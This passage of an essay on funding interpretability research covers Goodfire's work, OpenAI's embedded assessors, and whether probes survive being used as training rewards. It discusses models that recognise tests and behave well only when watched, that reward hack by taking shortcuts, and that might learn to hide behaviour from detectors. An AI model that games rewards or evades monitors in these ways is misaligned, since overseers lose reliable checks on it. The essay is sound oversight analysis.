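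Companies seem to have judged each tool by its results. Smith and colleagues became less hopeful about sparse autoencoders but were impressed by probes. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. A company that finds bad training data with such a tool can see the benefit whether or not it worries about catastrophe. But companies have information that outsiders lack. One of Anthropic's small demonstrations with Opus 4.6 couldn't be reproduced through the version available to customers, apparently because the result depended on fine details of how the model ran. Anthropic has released its code and versions of the tool for open models, so other researchers can at least test the method.

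The public learns about this work mainly through the press. Fortune (2025) quoted Apollo Research, an outside tester, which couldn't rule out that Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception was partly due to the model knowing it was being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported that the model didn't appear to be secretly misaligned. Stories about models that behave well only under observation can draw attention to interpretability, but they can also make readers less confident in every safety test, including tests that use interpretability. Test awareness is still a problem, as Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voices suspicion of tests significantly more often than earlier models.

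Governments have shown interest in interpretability, but that is weak evidence that they believe the results. American officials could support the recommended DARPA programme because current methods are inadequate. It would be stronger evidence if a regulator accepted an interpretability result as a reason to delay or allow a model's release.

### The cost of missing a public target

Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 makes the field's credibility depend partly on meeting a deadline. Published results are well short of that goal. On the benchmark for natural language autoencoders, the best tool without access to training data failed most of the time to find the one motive that had been planted, and a real model could have many problems that nobody planted.

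If the field missed the target, other researchers would probably lose the least confidence, because they can read the experiments and many never believed the promise. Companies would keep the tools that work. Officials and the public would have more reason to feel misled, because they were less able to judge Amodei's promise when he made it. They might also dismiss probes and other useful methods along with the promised brain scan.

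Claiming success too early would do more harm. There is no agreed list of model problems, so a company could choose the ones its tools detect well and announce that it had met the goal of detecting "most model problems." If a model passed such a scan and then caused serious damage, people would have good reason to distrust the next scan too. A narrower promise, such as finding planted motives in half of the audits that outsiders design and score, would be easier to break, but people outside the field could tell whether researchers had kept it.

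## Would a field paid for by customers neglect oversight?

Customers mostly pay for answers they can use, and overseers want some of the same answers. A business that relies on a language model wants it to work consistently and invent fewer facts. If the model does something strange, the business wants to know why.

Work on other oversight questions has no obvious buyer. A hidden goal does not harm the customer until the model acts on it, and much of the damage may then fall on other people. Developers have even less reason to pay for checks on whether a model knows it is being tested. If a model scores 0% for misbehaviour, its developer has a good result to publish, and checking whether the model recognised the test can only weaken that result. Anthropic did check with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so companies sometimes look without a commercial reason. But few would hire an outside firm to collect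 evidence against their own model just before its release.

The customers with the most reason to check a model for hidden goals often can't examine its internals. A bank choosing between two leading models, for example, probably can't inspect either one, because most developers of such models keep the internals private. Those developers can look, but they would rather not find a reason to delay a launch. Open models are an exception, because anyone can download and examine them.

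### What Goodfire works on

Goodfire is the best test case because it has to earn money from interpretability and says it cares about safety. Much of its work is finding faults in models. According to Ai2, a research institute that releases its models' training data and code, Goodfire used these materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, then tested fixes that kept the benefits of the training. Any company that retrains a model could use this method, whatever it thinks about catastrophic risk.

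Goodfire has also studied reward hacking, which overseers care about a lot. A model reward hacks when it finds a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task, such as stealing the answers to a test. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports this in 50–96% of runs across three leading open models, depending on the model and the benchmark. Using simple made-up examples of code, the researchers found a direction in the models' activity that accompanies cheating. To check what the direction meant, they looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly, which included a passage about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than to be fast.

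Probes based on this signal caught some cheating that a second language model missed when reading the first model's written reasoning. Probes are also inexpensive, which matters when there are many transcripts to check. Anthropic's investigation of its security incidents covered 481 million. But at that volume, a probe that wrongly flagged one transcript in 1,000 would leave 481,000 false alarms to check.

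The high rates of reward hacking include fairly mild cases, such as a model copying a solution from memory after being told to work it out. Still, the study is oversight research from a company that has to satisfy investors. Customers also have a reason to pay for such research, because they don't want code that only passes the tests. The study is therefore good evidence that customers will fund some oversight, but weak evidence that they will fund the search for a goal that doesn't affect how well the code works.

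Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit. This permits unprofitable safety work but doesn't fund it. According to an early safety statement from Goodfire, the company removed features associated with malicious behaviour before releasing its Ember platform. That was sensible for a product that let customers turn features up, but an auditor would want those features, and safety researchers had to ask Goodfire for access to them.

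### Teaching a model to invent less

Goodfire's method for reducing hallucinations is the clearest example of something customers want that could make oversight harder. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tested it on Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, in *Features as Rewards*.

The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to give the kind of answer that scored well. The score often comes from a person, another model or an automatic check. Here it comes from a probe that reads internal activity for signs that a statement is invented. If *p* is the probe's probability that the statement is invented, a simplified version of the reward would be

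reward = 1 − p.

Suppose someone asks when a little-known bridge opened. In one attempt the model answers "1931", the probe gives p = 0.8, and the reward is 0.2. In another the model says it doesn't know, the probe gives p = 0.1, and the reward is 0.9. Training makes the second answer more likely. A model could also score well by never stating any facts, so it matters that Gemma kept its performance on standard benchmarks.

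*Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary of the paper, explains that the probe can still monitor the model after training, which lets the system improve its answers by using more computing power. One simple way would be to draft several answers and keep the one with the lowest *p*.

With training and probes together, the model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original. The whole improvement can't be attributed to training alone, because the probes were also running during the test.

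### What happens to the detector?

Many safety researchers object to training on internals, which means using readings of a model's internal activity to train it. They worry that the model will learn to keep the bad behaviour and change the activity that reveals it. The detector would then wrongly indicate that training had removed the behaviour, and the developers would lose an independent check. This worry is behind Amodei's comparison of interpretability to a hidden exam.

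A detector can become less reliable even if the model never learns to hide anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes 100 false statements and a probe catches 98 of them. Training against the probe removes 90 of those 98 but neither of the two the probe missed. Ten false statements are left, and the probe catches eight, so its detection rate has fallen from 98% to 80%. If training had removed all 98, the probe would catch neither of the remaining two, and the model would appear to make no false statements.

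This is an excellent trade for invented facts, since customers would much rather have two errors than 100. But a single hidden goal that the probe misses could matter more than all the ones it catches, and a clean reading would encourage people to stop looking.

Goodfire's Tom McGrath accepts that simple versions of the technique fail in this way. In Goodfire's essay on intentional design, he says the company guards against this by running the reward probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training writes an answer, the frozen copy reads it, and the probe examines the copy's activity. The model in training can't raise its reward by rearranging its own internals, because the probe doesn't examine them. It has to change what it writes, though it might still find wording that the probe scores wrongly.

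McGrath reports that this held up through billions of tokens of training. To his surprise, the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's own activity. This is encouraging, but hallucination may be an easy case. A model can often avoid inventing a fact by admitting that it doesn't know, so it can probably learn to be honest more easily than it can learn to evade the probe.

The details of the training matter a lot. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) studied a very small model that solves arithmetic puzzles. A simple probe detected almost perfectly whether the model's solutions were correct, but when they added the probe to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. The same happened in a model three times the size. This was a student project on one kind of puzzle, but it is a useful warning that training a model against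 an accurate detector can still make the model much worse.

McGrath proposes solving the hidden exam problem by using some interpretability tools for training and different ones for testing. Tools used in training can't use much compute because they run constantly. Testing can be slower and more thorough because a developer can do it once, on the finished model, for example by giving AI agents plenty of time to investigate the model's internals. McGrath admits that all the proposed solutions are still hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a leading model. He also points out that many of today's tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so training against one could weaken others.

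Nanda, who has worked on such methods, defends researching them but isn't sure that developers should use them on leading models. He argues that all training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what people want, that developers accept this risk when they train on behaviour, and that experiments could show whether internals are more fragile. After training against one fixed probe, other tools might still work, or researchers might be able to fit a new probe. He worries more about methods that keep retraining the probe, since these could push a model towards internals that no probe can read. He also doubts that there is much of a check to protect yet, because he doesn't know of a lie detector he would trust.

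Nanda expects the technical inconvenience to keep such methods out of leading models for a while. Other researchers think a competent engineer could add a probe to the reward within days, and that companies would use a profitable method unless someone had already shown it was harmful. On that view the research matters even more, but the people doing it shouldn't depend on selling the method.

Nanda makes a good case for experiments on small and open models, where ruining a detector does little harm. McGrath's proposal is harder to fund, because customers have a reason to buy training tools that improve a product but less reason to buy testing tools that mostly find problems. McGrath still expects Goodfire to build investigating agents, because its scientific work needs them. That work could well pay for building the tools, but someone would still have to pay for using them on a model whose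 owner would rather not know about its problems.

### Goodfire inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as its first "embedded assessors", outside groups whose staff examine its models from within the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a description of Goodfire's assignment, which is to send interpretability researchers and use its own platform to analyse the models' internals. The work is mainly for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", and its primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Goodfire will publish findings as the work progresses.

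OpenAI's rules for the scheme let assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. The rules also cover disclosure of conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in September that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. A delay is reasonable for a security hole, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a model has an unwanted goal if it means the public learns of the finding after the model's release.

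Goodfire's commercial standing does not seem to have won it much access that a charity would have lacked, because charities got access under the same scheme. METR, a non-profit, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Transluce, also a non-profit, will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will spend six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw written reasoning.

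METR was assessing models in partnership with their developers before Goodfire existed. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past assessments of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. Evaluators have since gained deeper access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company provided its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. Transluce expects its work inside OpenAI to give it even deeper access, to internal information that outside evaluators haven't usually seen.

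Of the four assignments, Goodfire's is the most directly concerned with model internals and the closest to OpenAI's everyday work. Its platform and commercial experience may have helped it get the assignment, as may the skill of its staff or Altman's interest in Cammarata's research, which The Information reported the same day. Nobody can tell which of these reasons mattered without a case in which OpenAI turned away a charity offering equally good interpretability tools.

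### The price of being useful

Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's assignment looked a lot like contract work, though he was glad OpenAI was getting the help. Debugging training runs could well make models safer sooner than a public report would. But an assessor whose main readers are the company's own researchers has less reason to publish something that embarrasses the company.

The other assessors' plans make omissions easier to notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working for four months on whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo has promised two public reports, and OpenAI has listed the four claims it will assess, including that training didn't encourage such behaviour and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it, so readers would notice if the reports left one out. Goodfire has promised findings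 along the way, but readers have no list to check them against.

Payment is another difference. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI is covering computing costs and providing equipment and a place to work. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments either, although companies let it use their models for free. Goodfire is a business, and OpenAI is a potential large customer that recently considered buying it. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale, which is some evidence that it wants to stay independent. Goodfire also has an opposing interest because Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, owns shares in it. Disclosing these interests lets readers allow for them but doesn't remove them.

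Refusing payment doesn't make an assessor fully independent. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about. Transluce controls the rest of its report, can say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions, and will give the full version to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo has to accept redactions too, even of evidence behind its conclusions, but OpenAI can't demand them just because a finding is unfavourable.

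The evaluators' access is disputed. In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its terms aren't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. By 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, complained that the company had reduced the work to part of a single model's training.

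An assessor that finds these terms unacceptable can complain or leave. Leaving is probably harder for a company that hopes to sell its platform to OpenAI and its competitors, since few developers are that large.

### When a bigger field does less oversight

Customers could take over a large part of interpretability without reducing oversight, if they made the whole field big enough. Suppose that total funding grows by a factor *k* and the share spent on oversight falls to a fraction *f* of what it was. Oversight funding is then *k* × *f* times its old level, so it shrinks if

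f < 1 / k.

If broadening the field triples total funding, oversight shrinks only when its share falls below a third of what it was.

In a hypothetical example, the field has $30 million a year and spends 40% of it, or $12 million, on oversight questions. The table shows what oversight would receive after the field grows:

| Total funding afterwards | Oversight gets 30% | Oversight gets 20% | Oversight gets 10% | Share needed to keep $12 million |
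|---|---|---|---|---|
| $45 million (1.5 times) | $13.5 million | $9 million | $4.5 million | 26.7% |
| $90 million (3 times) | $27 million | $18 million | $9 million | 13.3% |
| $150 million (5 times) | $45 million | $30 million | $15 million | 8% |

If the field's funding grew fivefold, oversight's share could fall from 40% to 10% and its funding would still rise by $3 million. People who complain about a falling share may therefore be overlooking an increase in funding. But if the field grew by only half, a fall to 20% would cut oversight's funding by a quarter.

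If customers and safety funders compete for the same few researchers, pay goes up and each dollar buys less work. Suppose total funding triples, oversight gets 20% of it, and the cost of each researcher rises by 60%. Oversight's $18 million then buys only as much work as $11.25 million did before, so oversight shrinks slightly even though its budget grew by half. If costs rise by a factor of *c*, the break-even share becomes *f* = *c* / *k*. In this example, oversight would need 21.3% of the field's money instead of 13.3%.

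If prices stay constant, customers' money can't reduce work on oversight unless someone else withdraws money. Suppose the original $12 million for oversight all came from safety donors, and customers add $60 million, of which 5% pays for oversight. If the donors stay, oversight funding grows to $15 million. If they decide that customers now fund the field and cut their grants by more than a quarter, it falls below $12 million. The biggest danger may be that donors see a booming field and leave, even though customers are paying for research on different questions.

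Nobody can yet do this calculation with actual figures, because companies don't publish how much they spend on interpretability or how much of that goes to oversight. The split is also hard to define, since a probe for reward hacking could count as oversight, product quality or both.

### Who could pay for the unpopular questions

The simplest remedy is for donors to reserve grants for questions that customers avoid. Schmidt Sciences does something close to this by limiting its pilot to deception. A fixed commitment protects oversight better than a target share because it doesn't depend on how fast the commercial side grows. In the example above, a promise of $12 million a year would maintain the old level of funding, but if costs rose by 60%, the donor would have to raise it to $19.2 million to support the same work.

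Grants can pay for people and computing power, but they don't give researchers access to closed models. They are best suited to work on open models, such as comparing how detectors perform before and after someone trains a model against them. Once the results are published, developers can train against any detector they read about, so someone needs to keep a few good tests private.

Independent auditors could do that and also examine closed models. METR and Transluce show that an auditor can get access without taking the company's money, but someone else then has to pay the staff, so this remedy also needs grants. For now, an auditor also needs the developer's invitation to examine a closed model. The three assessments on METR's list that had no company involvement were all of open models from China. A developer of a closed model can invite a less demanding auditor next time, though shared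 standards would make such a switch more obvious. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which would let readers compare them with the conditions other auditors accepted.

A law could give auditors the right to examine models' internals without a developer's invitation, protect their right to publish and stop developers from choosing their own auditor. OpenAI says its November agreements fulfil commitments it made under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises that AI companies signed in September, but a company can interpret a voluntary promise narrowly. The law shouldn't prescribe a particular interpretability test, since none is reliable enough yet and developers would start training their models to pass it.

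Lawmakers could also make developers pay for more of the harm their models cause. In the earlier example of a $10 million audit, a developer that would bear only a tenth of the damage from a missed flaw had no financial reason to pay. If the law made it bear a fifth or more, the audit would at least cover its own cost, and developers might become customers for work that looks for flaws. But liability works poorly for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth. For those, somebody has to pay for the search in advance. Donors could do that, but they can't buy a right of access.
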